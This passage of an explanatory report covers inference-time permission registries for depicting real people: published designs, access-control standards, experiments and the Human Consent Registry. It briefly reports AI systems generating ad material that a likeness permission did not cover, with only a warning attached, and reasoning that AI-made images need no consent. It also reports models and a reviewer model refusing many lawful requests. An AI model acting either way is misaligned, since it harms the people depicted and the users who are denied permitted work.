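# Generative Models That Check a Permission Registry Before Depicting Real People

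## What a permission check is and where it happens

Generative AI systems can produce images, video and speech in which a recognizable real person does or says something that person never did or said. In some designs, software looks the person up in an outside database before the model generates anything, and uses the result to decide whether to proceed. The lookup and the resulting decision make up the permission check. The database is called a permission registry, and a third party runs it. Each entry, called a permission record, states who allows or refuses which use, on what terms and for how long. The subject is the person whose name, face or voice is involved, and a likeness is any recognizable representation of that person, AI-generated or not. The generation service is the product that takes a user's request and runs the model.

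A permission check happens at inference time, when a trained model answers a request. Most of the public argument about consent and AI concerns an earlier stage, when developers collect training data. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) call inference time an overlooked opportunity for consent and propose a system of two AI agents and a consent registry.

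### One request from start to finish

In an invented case, a cosmetics company's marketing team asks a video service for a fifteen-second clip of the actor Marta Ellery holding the company's face cream and saying she uses it every morning. The team says the clip is for paid ads on Instagram. Ellery is alive, and nobody has asked for her permission.

The service first has to recognize that the request involves a real person. Here the full name and the word "actor" are enough. Recognition is harder if the team uploads a photograph and writes only "make her smile and hold the jar", or describes Ellery by a role she once played. A request for "a woman in her forties" refers to nobody in particular, so the service has nobody's consent to look up. Only the service controls this step. If it misses the reference, it sends no query, and neither Ellery nor the registry's operator learns of the request.

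Next, the service has to work out which person the team means. Two actors may share a name, one actor may work under two names, and a face in a photograph has to be matched against a reference. The service does the matching but can only use the identifiers the registry holds, so the result depends on both. Even if every later step works correctly, a mistake here can lead the registry to return a valid record for a different Marta Ellery.

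The next step is the query, and three parties control different parts of it. Ellery, or an agent acting for her, decides what her record permits. The registry's operator decides who may write a record, what proof of identity to demand and how soon a change shows up in replies. The service chooses whether to send the query, unless a law or contract requires it to. The Human Consent Registry, for example, is voluntary, so AI companies would have to agree to follow it, as Henning reports in *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament*.

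When the reply arrives, the service compares it with the requested use. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, gave five AI systems a similar task, a paid skincare advertisement showing a real person, and wrote sample records for it. A typical record contains a status, a line on who granted permission, one permitted purpose, start and end dates, and a line on withdrawal. Suppose Ellery's record grants a speaker portrait in a printed conference program until September 2027. The record is genuine and in force, but it does not cover a face cream ad. A permission's scope is the set of purposes, channels, forms and dates it covers. Comparing scopes takes some judgment, because it may be unclear, for example, whether permission for "social media promotion" extends to a paid endorsement.

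Permission can also be conditional. Ellery might allow advertising only if she is paid and approves the script. Under XACML 3.0, a general access-control standard from OASIS that doesn't address likeness, the software protecting a resource may grant access only if it can interpret the attached obligations and can and will fulfill them. By that rule, a video service with no way to pay Ellery would have to refuse.

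In the last step, the service carries out the outcome of the check. Ren's experiment used three outcomes: allow, block, or request verification. The service allows the use if a record covers the purpose and is in force. It blocks the use if the person has refused, has given permission only for another purpose, or has withdrawn permission. If the registry has no record, or the marketing team merely says that Ellery agreed on the phone, the right answer in Ren's scheme is to request verification. Blocking would also prevent the use, but requesting verification gives the team a way to reach Ellery's agent.

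Ellery controls only the content of her record. The marketing team can influence the check because the service knows the purpose only from what the team typed. After downloading a clip it described as an "internal test", the team can run it as a national campaign. Hutiri and colleagues would have the service ask how the user intends to distribute the output and restrict sharing accordingly, but the service would still be relying on what the user says.

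### Identity, provenance and permission

Now suppose the team attaches a portrait of Ellery, made by an image model, to its request. A signed record attached to the file describes the portrait as AI-generated and names the cosmetics company as copyright holder. The service faces three separate questions about the portrait.

The likeness in the advertisement is Ellery's, however the file was made. The file came from an image model, through the company's account. That is its provenance, the information on a file's origin and later changes. C2PA, the main technical standard in this area, records such a history and binds the claims to the file with cryptographic signatures. Knowing whose likeness it is and where the file came from doesn't settle whether Ellery has permitted the advertisement. The company may well own the file and still have no right to put her face on a jar of cream.

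Conversely, an ordinary phone snapshot with no provenance record can be fully licensed for an ad campaign. A perfect face match shows that the woman is Ellery, but not that she agreed to anything.

Ren points to laws that treat an image's artificial origin separately from the consent of the person shown. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires machine-readable labels on some AI-generated material and a disclosure with deepfakes, but neither duty concerns consent. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", which the statute defines as digital humans whom nobody would recognize as an identifiable real person. This definition excludes the portrait of Ellery. In some of Ren's test runs, AI systems missed the distinction between origin and consent, and reasoned that an AI-generated image shows no real person and so needs nobody's permission. Ren proposes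 that a service establish whose likeness an image carries before it considers where the image came from.

### Training opt-outs, blocklists and takedown

A subject who dislikes what AI does with her face has other instruments, and each acts at a different point.

An opt-out from training data restricts what goes into the model. Website owners usually express it in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site automated crawlers may visit, or in tags attached to pages and files. Hutiri and colleagues object that this lets a rights holder choose only between consenting permanently to every future use of a model and staying out altogether. An opt-out also comes too late for any model that has already learned from the data. Developers can train later models on that model's output, and nobody can then trace whose work those models depend on. According to a dialogue published by WIPO, the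 UN agency for intellectual property, many platforms, especially social media, strip metadata from files, which removes any opt-out stored there.

If a user supplies a photograph of someone, it hardly matters whether that person appeared in the model's training data. Ren made the AI-generated portrait for the experiment this way, by giving ChatGPT's image generator an ordinary photo and asking for a new portrait that preserved the person's identity. A training opt-out would not have prevented this, though a permission check could have. However, a permission check at inference time does not keep anyone's photographs out of a training set. In principle, one registry can serve both stages. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) describes permissions that AI platforms can query "before ingesting or generating" protected material, and that attach to the work or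 identity itself rather than to a web address.

A blocklist, a fixed list of names that a service refuses to depict, acts at the same moment as a permission check. It is fast and needs no outside party, so it keeps working when someone else's server goes down. But it can't tell permitted uses from unpermitted ones. If Ellery's name is on the list, the service refuses the cosmetics company, the studio that has a signed contract with her, and possibly Ellery herself. The service also decides who goes on the list, so it doesn't protect people the service has never heard of. Hutiri and colleagues argue for checking consent largely because it can allow the uses a subject has permitted, where a guardrail would block every mention of the name.

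Takedown happens after publication, when somebody reports a clip and the platform removes it. Bailey, in *Identity Is Becoming Infrastructure*, an opinion piece in favor of registries, complains that by then people have already seen the fake, and removal can't undo that. But takedown can also remove clips that never went through a permission check, such as those made with a downloaded model on a home computer or with a service that consults no registry. Ellery would want both permission checks and takedown. European Union law has rules at both stages for sexual deepfakes. Yokota (2026), in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, separates the consent and provider conditions in the amended AI Act from the reporting and remedies in the Digital Services Act.

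### No record, and no answer

A service needs a rule for each of the two ways a query about Ellery can fail to return a record. The registry may reply that it has no record of her, or an outage, a timeout or a garbled message may prevent a usable reply.

The default determines what the service does when the registry has no record for a person. Under default deny, the service treats the absence of a record as a refusal, and under default allow, it treats the absence as permission. The failure mode determines what the service does when it cannot get an answer from the registry. It refuses the request if it fails closed and proceeds if it fails open.

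People often treat a missing policy and a check that could not be completed as the same case, and some of the technical vocabulary encourages this. XACML has four possible answers to a request for access: "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" (no policy covers the request) and "Indeterminate" (the system could not evaluate it, for instance because of a network error). The standard describes a "deny-biased" enforcement point, which refuses on anything except "Permit", and a "permit-biased" one, which grants access on anything except "Deny". Each of these treats "NotApplicable" and "Indeterminate" the same way. The standard's basic enforcement point leaves the behavior undefined for both, so a designer has to choose, and can choose differently for each. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor, keeps the same four answers.

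The US standards agency NIST also treats them separately. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces the entry in NIST's catalog of security controls for denying network traffic by default and allowing it by exception. Another entry in the catalog, which Open Security Architecture lists as "Fail Secure", is for keeping a system out of unsafe states when a boundary device fails. Both entries concern networks, but the same distinction applies to a registry and gives four combinations.

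| Rules the service follows | Registry replies "no record" | Registry does not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Default deny, fail closed | Refuse | Refuse |
| Default deny, fail open | Refuse | Generate |
| Default allow, fail closed | Generate | Refuse |
| Default allow, fail open | Generate | Generate |

Of the mixed rows, default allow with fail closed suits a registry that mainly collects refusals, because an empty reply means that nobody has objected, while an outage hides any objections. Default deny with fail open is harder to defend, since it protects an unregistered person only while the registry is up, and anyone able to cut the connection can generate anything. A company might still end up with it because it does not want its product to stop working whenever a third party's server does.

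The choice of default matters more day to day, because most people will not have registered anywhere. Default allow exposes all of them to false allows, which are uses that go through although the subject has not permitted them. Default deny protects them, but users have to wait even for people who would have agreed. (Strictly, a false block is the refusal of a use the subject has permitted, as when the service fails to find an existing permission.) Hutiri and colleagues choose default deny, which they call "opt-out by default". In their worked example, a request involves a song with no entry in the registry, and that absence alone would be enough for the request to be refused.

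### The model or the software around it

Either the generative model or ordinary software can make the decision. In Ren's main experiment, a model made it. Each system received a written policy, the request, an image and the permission record, and was instructed to act as an image platform's review step before generation. In XACML, ordinary software makes the decision by comparing the attributes of a request against rules written in advance.

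Ordinary code can compare today's date with an expiry date, and nothing a user types into the prompt changes the result. A language model is much better suited to working out that "the lead from that hospital show" means Marta Ellery, or that "a morning-routine testimonial" is an advertisement. A system might sensibly use a model to extract the person and the purpose and leave the comparison to code, although the code would not catch an error in the extraction.

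A permission decision also has to be enforced, and OASIS assigns deciding and enforcing to separate components. Ren reports that without an explicit rule in the prompt, one system often wrote the advertising material and added a warning that the license did not cover it. Enforcement matters here because a warning does not stop anyone from using the finished material. Ren concludes that whoever deploys the model has to supply the rule with each request. Services already put controls around their models. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) mentions real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs. A registry lookup could run at the same point.

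There are five kinds of evidence on how well these checks work: published designs, registries and products in use, calculation, controlled experiments on models, and the record of older systems with similar problems (C2PA, the certificates that let browsers verify websites, robots.txt, and opt-out registries in other fields). Very little of it comes from a live generation service querying a live registry. Hutiri and colleagues offer an architecture and a worked example, but acknowledge that nobody has established how accurate such verification can be. Ren measured real systems, but pasted the permission records into the prompt as text, so the results show how a model reads a record, not whether a service would find the right one.

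## Published designs for checking consent at generation time

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI give the most detailed published account of how a request moves from prompt to decision. Their design is for creative work in general, so a permission record can cover a song or a drawing style as well as a voice or a face. A "rights holder" sets the terms, and this may be a record label rather than the performer.

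### Two agents and a registry

A user types a request and may add an image or a recording. The User Intent Agent extracts what the user wants and lists the unique entities the request refers to, such as a named singer or song. It sends both to the Opt-in Agent, which determines whether anyone holds rights in those entities and then queries the Consent Registry, the design's permission registry. For each entity, the registry returns either the rights holder's conditions or a null result. The Opt-in Agent compares the conditions with the user's intent and sends the outcome to the User Intent Agent, which informs the user. Generation can start if the request passes; otherwise, the User Intent Agent suggests a permissible version. The system logs each check and any later download or distribution of the output so that rights holders can claim credit and payment.

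The design follows four principles for rights holders: control, nuance, time limits and transparency. Control starts with denying use by default. Nuance means rights holders can set conditions as fine-grained as they like. They can also grant permission for a limited period, and change or revoke it later. For transparency, they can look up their current permissions and get reports on the Opt-in Agent's queries.

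Such a report can tell them only what the registry learns from a query. In the paper's worked example, the Opt-in Agent requests only the conditions attached to two names. The registry could therefore tell Marta Ellery that somebody had asked about her, but not that they wanted to show her selling face cream. It could report the purpose only if services included it in their queries, which would share details of their users' requests with a third party.

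### How conditions attach to a prompt

Hutiri and colleagues assume that a rights holder consents to a request if and only if it meets every condition the rights holder has set. To check a prompt against those conditions, the software has to split it into parts that the conditions can refer to. Hutiri and colleagues split it into descriptors, transformations and qualifiers.

A descriptor is the main thing the user wants in the output. It is generic if it names a category, such as "anime", and specific if it names a unique entity, such as Studio Ghibli. It is original if the user supplies something new, such as their own photo or song. A transformation modifies a descriptor and can also be generic or specific, or it can follow a rule that refers to nobody, such as "more blue" or "in B-flat minor". Qualifiers describe the output's quality, distribution and purpose. In the prompt "Turn this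 image into a Ghibli anime style", the uploaded image is the descriptor and Ghibli's style is a specific transformation. The user could add the qualifier "for an Instagram post".

Only specific descriptors and specific transformations refer to someone who could have written a record, so only these lead to a lookup. A rights holder can agree to only one of these roles, release only some works, and use qualifiers to limit where the output goes. In the face cream request, Ellery is a specific descriptor, "fifteen-second" is a quality qualifier, Instagram is the distribution and a paid advertisement is the purpose. She could allow her use as a descriptor but rule out paid advertisements.

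The scheme works less well for likeness when users upload their own material. Hutiri and colleagues treat consent as implicit for original descriptors, which makes sense for a song the user wrote. But a user can also upload a photograph they took of Ellery in the street without her consent. The system then checks for her consent only if the User Intent Agent recognizes her in the picture and lists her as a specific entity.

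### "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice

The paper's example uses the conditions of a pilot partnership between the musician Grimes and the companies CreateSafe and TuneCore. A user requests a song made from "Rolling in the Deep" with Grimes's voice. The User Intent Agent finds two unique entities: the song, which is a specific descriptor, and Grimes's voice, which is a specific transformation. The Opt-in Agent classifies the first as a song and the second as an artist, then queries the registry for both.

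The lookup for Grimes shows that she permits her voice as a specific descriptor and lets users combine it with original descriptors. The request fails on these conditions because she has not permitted transformations and the song, "Rolling in the Deep", is not the user's own. The Opt-in Agent can stop there, but the request would also fail on the song because the lookup finds no record for it.

According to Hutiri and colleagues, the same user could use Grimes's voice by uploading an original recording and lyrics. This permission is harder to derive from the record than the refusal. Putting Grimes's voice on a user's recording looks like a specific transformation of an original descriptor, and the record permits no transformations. The request passes only if the software classes the voice as a second descriptor that the user combines with the first. So the outcome can depend on how an agent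 parses a sentence, even when the record is correct and nobody disputes what Grimes wants. A registry would need definitions precise enough for two services to parse the same prompt the same way.

The song also shows why one title may need several registry entries. The rights in a composition (its melody and lyrics) are separate from the rights in a particular recording, and different people often hold them. A user who wants only the melody does not need permission from the owner of the recording.

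### The authors' own objections

Hutiri and colleagues report no working system and no measurements, and they raise several objections themselves.

The authors mostly leave the practical questions open. Rights holders in the same work may disagree, and the authors expect difficulty in agreeing on how to settle such conflicts. A large registry needs the industry's support, and it is unclear who should own it or how it would operate across countries with different laws. It is also uncertain how accurate verification can be, partly because users may word their requests to get around the conditions. Conflicts between rights holders should be rarer for faces than for songs, since a face normally belongs to one living person, although an agency or an estate may also claim rights over its use.

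Bias is another objection. Users tend to name artists they have heard of, so a system that pays whoever a prompt names will pay famous artists most. Existing music models also handle music from the Global North best. The paper concedes that its design cannot fix this, and asks for equally good output across artists' genders, regions, languages and genres. Equal quality would help obscure artists only when users name them.

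Many creators reject AI in their field on any terms because they expect it to take their income. Hutiri and colleagues reply that consent checks don't replace regulation and labor protections, but do improve on today's opt-outs. If a singer refuses all uses, default deny would protect her from direct imitation but not from competition by generic output, since a prompt like "a sad piano ballad" triggers no lookup.

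### Three broader frameworks

Other authors have published frameworks that cover more of a permission's life and describe the moment of checking in less detail.

*Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) describes a system that tracks rights by individual file. ARC stands for authenticity, rights and compensation. A developer identifies a file by its C2PA metadata or, if a platform has stripped that, by a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content, then uses that identifier to look the file up in a registry. The file's license is written in ODRL, a machine-readable language for usage terms, and the rights holder can update it. A separate ledger tracks which licenses the rights holder has issued or withdrawn, and software can pay royalties automatically.

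The framework is meant to clear rights for AI training, which limits how much of it carries over to a permission check. A user who types Ellery's name supplies no file, so there is no fingerprint to look up. Balan and colleagues also enforce licenses through contract terms rather than access control, whereas a permission check must be able to stop the generation. Their treatment of updatable and revocable terms would carry over more easily. They compared seven existing systems with their framework, and none fully covered all three parts. They also found no standard for rights or compensation comparable to C2PA for provenance. Many of these systems identify the rights holder by a blockchain wallet address, which shows that someone controls a cryptographic key but not that the face in question is theirs.

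*DIRF* (Atta, Baig and colleagues, 2025) presents a Digital Identity Rights Framework of 63 controls, seven in each of nine domains, and labels each control as legal, technical or a hybrid. Several concern likeness: preventing unauthorized digital twins, restricting voice cloning without consent, ending the modeling of a person on request, and paying that person a percentage for each use of a clone. Most entries are a single line stating a requirement, without specifying the query a service should send or the reply it should expect. The closest thing to a permission check is a module called "Consent-Gated Identity Generation", which is planned for a later phase.

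DIRF is useful mainly as a checklist, because Atta and colleagues' evaluation gives little reason to think its controls work. They ran each prompt through GPT-4 three times and list the ten riskiest. The list has only four different sentences, such as "Use this avatar clone in ads without licensing", and GPT-4 blocked one of the ten prompts. That case appears as a pass in one table and as a failure in another. They conclude that the framework raises the accuracy of consent enforcement from near 0% to over 90%, but the tables contain no run with the framework in place.

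Ren reduced the list to five controls and gave each one a test that an outsider could run.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Permission for one use passes as permission for another | The service blocks an out-of-scope request |
| Provenance | A provenance record passes as proof of permission | Adding provenance leaves the decision unchanged |
| Attribution | Viewers cannot tell that AI was used or who holds the rights | The output carries the required signal |
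| Settlement | Generation leaves no usage or payment record to audit | Usage record, price and payout match |
| Revocation | Past consent passes as permanent | The service blocks requests made after withdrawal |

The tests are the main improvement over the longer catalog, because a regulator or an actors' union could apply them to a service without seeing its code. Ren calls the framework a design hypothesis, and the accompanying experiments cover only scope, provenance and revocation.

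None of the five tests checks whether the service has identified the right person, so a service could pass them all while looking up the wrong Marta Ellery every time. The tests also don't cover whether the subject really wrote the record or what happens when the registry is down.

### Looking up a face without revealing it

A registry that recognizes faces has to store data to compare them with, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) proposes a registry that can confirm a match without disclosing the stored face data. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement about a secret without revealing it. For example, someone can prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth.

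Face-recognition software turns a picture into a descriptor, a list of 512 numbers in the models they tested. Ellery registers her descriptor *q* together with the terms on which others may use her likeness. Somebody who wants to use an image runs the same software on it and gets a second descriptor, *v*. The two count as the same person if the distance between them is at most a chosen threshold *R*, that is, if

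(*q*₁ − *v*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *v*₂)² + … + (*q*₅₁₂ − *v*₅₁₂)² ≤ *R*².

The proof shows that this inequality holds and reveals nothing else about *q* to the person asking. If it holds, that person reads Ellery's terms and is expected to follow them.

Awan and Collomosse's prototype, running on a laptop, took about 6.7 seconds to create a proof and about a third of a second to verify one. That is tolerable next to the time it takes to generate a video, but each proof compares only one pair of faces. At that speed, proving the comparison for 1,000 registered people would take nearly two hours. Someone who holds all the descriptors could search them first and prove only the match, but that would again mean keeping the descriptors in one place. Awan and Collomosse list proofs of membership in a set, time limits and compound terms as future work.

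The proof also hides only Ellery's stored descriptor, since the descriptor from the user's picture is a public input. The method needs a picture, so it cannot check a request that contains only a name.

### Consent to outputs nobody has foreseen

All these designs assume that people can usefully say in advance how others may depict them. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), who work at the AI company Hugging Face, doubt this. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, they argue that ordinary consent has a specific purpose, foreseeable results and a way to withdraw, and that generative AI undermines all three.

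The paper's central example is a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and permits its use for audiobooks. The same model could make the voice deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. The scope problem is that nobody can describe every possible output to the actor beforehand, so the consent was never properly informed. The temporality problem is that withdrawal, like a training opt-out, comes too late once a model has learned from the recordings. The autonomy trap is that a person's free choice to consent can create synthetic versions of them that behave in ways they would reject. The paper's term for these three problems together is the "consent gap".

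Checking every request solves much of the scope problem. The actor doesn't have to foresee the political endorsement, because the service compares each request with the record, and a record that permits only audiobooks doesn't cover it. But a category like "audiobook narration" is also open-ended, and includes many books the actor would hate to read aloud. The actor could insist on approving every script, which would make consent specific again, but a popular voice might attract hundreds of requests a day. Pistilli and Trevelin warn of consent fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention and agree to everything. A workable record probably needs broad categories for routine work and personal approval for the few uses the subject cares most about.

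A consent check helps less with the temporality problem. After someone revokes consent, the service can refuse new requests for their voice even though its model can still produce it. This takes far fewer resources than retraining the model, but it doesn't remove clips already in circulation.

The autonomy trap is the hardest to answer this way, partly because consent is often not a free choice. Pistilli and Trevelin cite a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority, which found that Facebook had abused its dominant position through excessive data collection. Users had to accept tracking across other services and sites to use Facebook. A studio could similarly make a sweeping permission record a condition of employment. The registry would then return a genuine record and the check would work as designed, even though the actor had no real power to refuse the terms. Pistilli and Trevelin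 want companies and lawmakers to take more of the responsibility. Default deny shifts some of it, but doesn't protect people who had to give permission to get work.

### Letting a model decide, or code

Hutiri and colleagues call two of their components "agents" but do not say whether a language model or ordinary code makes the final comparison. Code could check the conditions in the Grimes example, which are short fields marked "permitted", but a condition such as "nothing that makes me look foolish" needs interpretation.

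*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) distinguishes how a policy is written from how it is enforced. A policy can be strict, written in a formal language such as XACML, or fuzzy, written in ordinary prose. Enforcement can be hard, meaning deterministic and often with guarantees, or soft, meaning that a machine-learning model applies the policy and may fail. A registry could hold strict fields and still leave the decision to a model, as in Ren's experiments.

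The best figures on this choice come from research outside the field of likeness, so they apply here only by analogy. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,215 access requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that answer such requests from formal rules. It counted the programs' answers as correct, so the results show how often a model departs from rules that code applies exactly, but not whether those rules are well written.

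| Model | Correct | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 false denials |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | Few | 174 of 767 lawful requests denied |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | Approves too readily |

The strongest model performed almost as well as the code, with one wrong approval in 448. At that rate, it would wrongly approve about 220 of every 100,000 unpermitted requests, although a rate based on a single error is very uncertain. In that error, the model let a user view a whole folder because he owned one document in it. A service could make the same mistake by treating permission for one photograph as permission for the whole shoot.

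Jing and colleagues also found that some blocks did not reflect a decision by the model. In a separate test with 160 requests, they asked the models to set out the policy's requirements, their findings and the evidence. Qwen3.5-27B failed to produce a usable answer for 48 to 50 of the requests, and the smaller model for 117 to 124. The system blocked all of these, so counting only the harmful requests it stopped would make these failures look like caution. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer usable, but the larger model still wrongly denied five or six of the 80 lawful requests in each run. In the test against the formal rules, adding a second model, Safeguard, to review Qwen3.5-27B's output removed its one wrong approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests.

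Qwen3Guard, an ordinary content filter that sorts requests by fixed safety categories, did worst at telling permitted operations from forbidden ones. It let through 72 of 80 forbidden operations in the language tests. A refund or a face cream ad isn't unsafe in itself, so a service can't rely on its existing safety filter to check permissions.

Splitting the work between a language model and a logic solver seems to do better than leaving all of it to a model. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing compliance with organizational policies, the language model extracts the facts and the solver applies the rule. Rewriting vague policies as explicit conditions raised a model's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, even when the model still made the decision. Inconsistency between runs lowered accuracy by 7.0 percentage points when a model decided from the raw policy, and by 1.3 points when the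 solver decided.

Code also helps a subject who wants to dispute a clip. *SOCpilot* (2026), on AI-assisted responses to security incidents, chooses a rule engine over a second language model because each run leaves a trace of the rules the proposal violated, and the results do not shift when a provider updates its model. Ellery's lawyer could use such a trace to find out which field of her record the service relied on. However, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness". If a rule misclassifies testimonials as editorial content, the code will approve every face cream testimonial.

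A language model can also write the code that decides requests, instead of deciding each one itself. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model translates written access rules into executable code, which must then compile and pass tests. The model may produce different code from the same text on different runs, so the tests matter more than the translation. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) sets a sensible standard for these tests, counting a policy as correct only if it compiles, passes a style check, and gives the right answer both on requests it should permit and on requests it should deny.

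A registry could turn Ellery's conditions into rules when she writes her record. Her agent types "cosmetics only if I have seen the script", a model drafts the rule, and the agent reviews a dozen sample requests with their outcomes before approving it. The agent knows what Ellery meant and can catch any misreading once, before the rule is applied to real requests. Code can then check status, dates, payment and listed purposes, and send requests that fit no listed purpose to Ellery's agent for verification.

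To reduce the risk of misreading the marketing team's prompt, the service could show the team the fields it extracted ("paid advertisement, Instagram, Marta Ellery") and ask them to confirm these before the lookup. If the team confirms a false description, Ellery has a record of the false statement to act on if the clip appears elsewhere.

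## Registries and products in use since 2025

The Human Consent Registry, which opened in June 2026, is the closest operating equivalent to the registry that Hutiri and colleagues designed. The nonprofit behind it, the Human Consent Foundation, was originally called RSL Media. People can enroll and record what they allow. But a permission check also requires generation services to look up those records, and there is far less evidence of services that do this.

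### Enrolling in the Human Consent Registry

On 12 May 2026, RSL Media (2026) announced its Human Consent Standard, a specification for machine-readable permissions, and began letting people reserve a "Consent ID". The actor Cate Blanchett founded the organization with Nikki Hexum, its chief executive, and two technology executives, Doug Leeds and Eckart Walther. Blanchett opened the registry at the European Parliament in Brussels six weeks after the announcement. According to the Human Consent Foundation's homepage, *Protect Human Creativity*, the group does not license anything and wanted a name that did not suggest it does.

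Enrolling is free and mostly involves filling in a form. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*, people give their name, profession, and a website or social media account that helps identify them, then choose a consent level. They receive a Human Consent ID, which AI systems can look up. At launch, the registry was open to people in the United States and the European Union. Gizmodo also warned that enrolling means giving a lot of personal data to a third party.

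Registering also requires people to verify their identity, according to RSL Media's launch announcement, *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), which does not specify what proof they must show. An impostor could supply Marta Ellery's name, her job and a link to her Instagram account, so the value of her record depends heavily on identity verification.

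The registry opened with permissions for identity only, which covers name, image, likeness, voice, movement and "other signature or personal attributes". RSL Media planned to add creative works, fictional characters and trademarks later. Each category has three settings, which RSL Media compares to a traffic light: allowed, allowed with terms, and prohibited.

Software can act on green and red immediately, but yellow takes more work. The Human Consent Foundation's examples of terms are permission, credit, payment and limits. If Ellery chooses yellow, the reply to a request for a face cream ad is "allowed with terms". To decide whether to proceed, the service needs either her terms in a form it can compare with the request or somebody to ask. The standard provides for asking. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* quotes a passage under which AI systems evaluate a person's terms and,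 where required, connect to outside authorization or licensing through "license servers". A yellow record therefore works much like the "request verification" outcome in Ren's experiment, except that it also specifies where to send the request.

The green setting is the riskiest for the person who picks it. Someone who marks their whole identity as "allowed" has given the kind of open-ended consent that Pistilli and Trevelin warned about, and a service could cite the record to justify generating a political endorsement as well as an audiobook. Three settings are easy for the public to understand, but all the detail that Hutiri and colleagues wanted has to go in the terms under the yellow setting.

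Ellery doesn't have to handle requests herself, because people with an agent, manager or guild can route requests through what RSL Media calls an approved pathway. The law firm Venable advises talent representatives to consider contract clauses that both permit and require them to keep a client's registry permissions accurate. That would make sense for Ellery, because her agent knows which endorsement deals are in force this month and she may not.

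### Permissions attached to a person

The Human Consent Standard extends Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a 2025 standard that lets publishers state terms for AI use of their websites. RSL attaches terms to a web address, so a crawler can determine which terms apply from the address it has just visited. One example in the RSL specification licenses the content at the root of a site in return for attribution.

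Pictures of Ellery appear on thousands of websites, and she controls perhaps one of them. The Human Consent Standard therefore applies its terms to people and works "as abstract legal entities, rather than to individual digital assets", in a passage that RightsTech quotes. Her refusal is meant to cover a fan's photograph, a film still and a portrait newly generated by an image model.

This suits a permission check better than web terms do, because a typed prompt has no web address. But the service must first recognize the person, which is less exact than a crawler reading a web address.

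In *George Clooney, Tom Hanks, and Meryl Streep back new 'Human Consent Standard'*, Walther told Roth (2026) that AI systems can discover a declaration through a website's robots.txt file and then check it against the registry. This works for a crawler gathering training data, but when the marketing team types Ellery's name into a video service, no website is involved, so the service has to query the registry directly. RSL Media's pre-launch website, *About RSL*, describes a public database that AI platforms can query.

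In May 2026 the specification was public but not yet final, according to heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems*. Venable found that it did not yet define how the registry would handle jointly owned works or characters that belong to a studio. If a user asks for the surgeon whom Ellery played in a hospital drama, for example, the face belongs to her but the character may belong to the studio. Because the standard has separate categories for identities and characters, the service could find two genuine records with conflicting permissions.

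RSL Media's two launch announcements also leave out how long a service may reuse the registry's reply before checking again, which of two conflicting records prevails, and what to do while the registry is down. A service would need a rule for each before it could build a reliable check.

### Which AI companies query it

At the end of October 2026, the Human Consent Foundation's list of supporters included no AI developers. Its twelve entries were ten people from film, including the actors Tom Hanks and Viola Davis, plus Creative Artists Agency and the Music Artists Coalition. The press reports from the May and June launches named no company that had agreed to query the registry.

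Flawless, which makes AI tools for film editing and dubbing, comes closest to being an exception. Its co-chief executive, Scott Mann, praised the registry in RSL Media's June announcement but did not promise that Flawless would check it. The company also works mainly with studios that already have contracts with their actors, so a commitment from a company whose image or video generator is open to the public would matter much more.

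The publicity can make adoption seem wider than it is. Venable mentions more than 1,500 publishers, brands, technology companies and media organizations that support RSL, but that figure is for the older standard for web content. RSL Media wrote in May that AI systems "check" the registry before using protected rights, and in June that they "will be able to check" it. Its homepage has since returned to the present tense, but that wording describes how the system is supposed to work and isn't evidence that anyone is using it that way.

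"A registry will not solve all the problems overnight," Blanchett said at the launch, as Henning reports. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) describes the registry's premise as giving developers a single place to check, which they currently lack. That removes one excuse for not checking, but it doesn't give companies a commercial reason to check, and those that do will refuse some requests that their competitors accept. Venable expects reputation to be the main motive, and thinks the backing of a large talent agency could turn compliance into an industry expectation. This seems plausible for companies that want deals with Hollywood, but less so for small, obscure voice-cloning websites.

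RightsTech notes that the internet company Cloudflare can stop crawlers from reaching websites that use its network, so a crawler that ignores a publisher's RSL terms may get no content. The Human Consent Standard has no comparable way to block access to a person's likeness, because a user can upload a photograph of the person or the model may already be able to draw them.

### OpenAI's Sora cameos

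OpenAI began running its own consent system for likenesses nine months before the registry opened. Its Sora app, launched on 30 September 2025, made short videos with sound from text prompts. People who wanted to appear in the videos recorded themselves in the app to create a "cameo". The recording captured their face and voice and was also used to verify their identity, though the detection company Reality Defender reported defeating that check within a day. Users then chose who could use their cameo: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone.

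Cameo owners could see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. They could delete any of these videos and withdraw anyone's access to their cameo at any time. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also let them write restrictions in ordinary language, such as a ban on political commentary.

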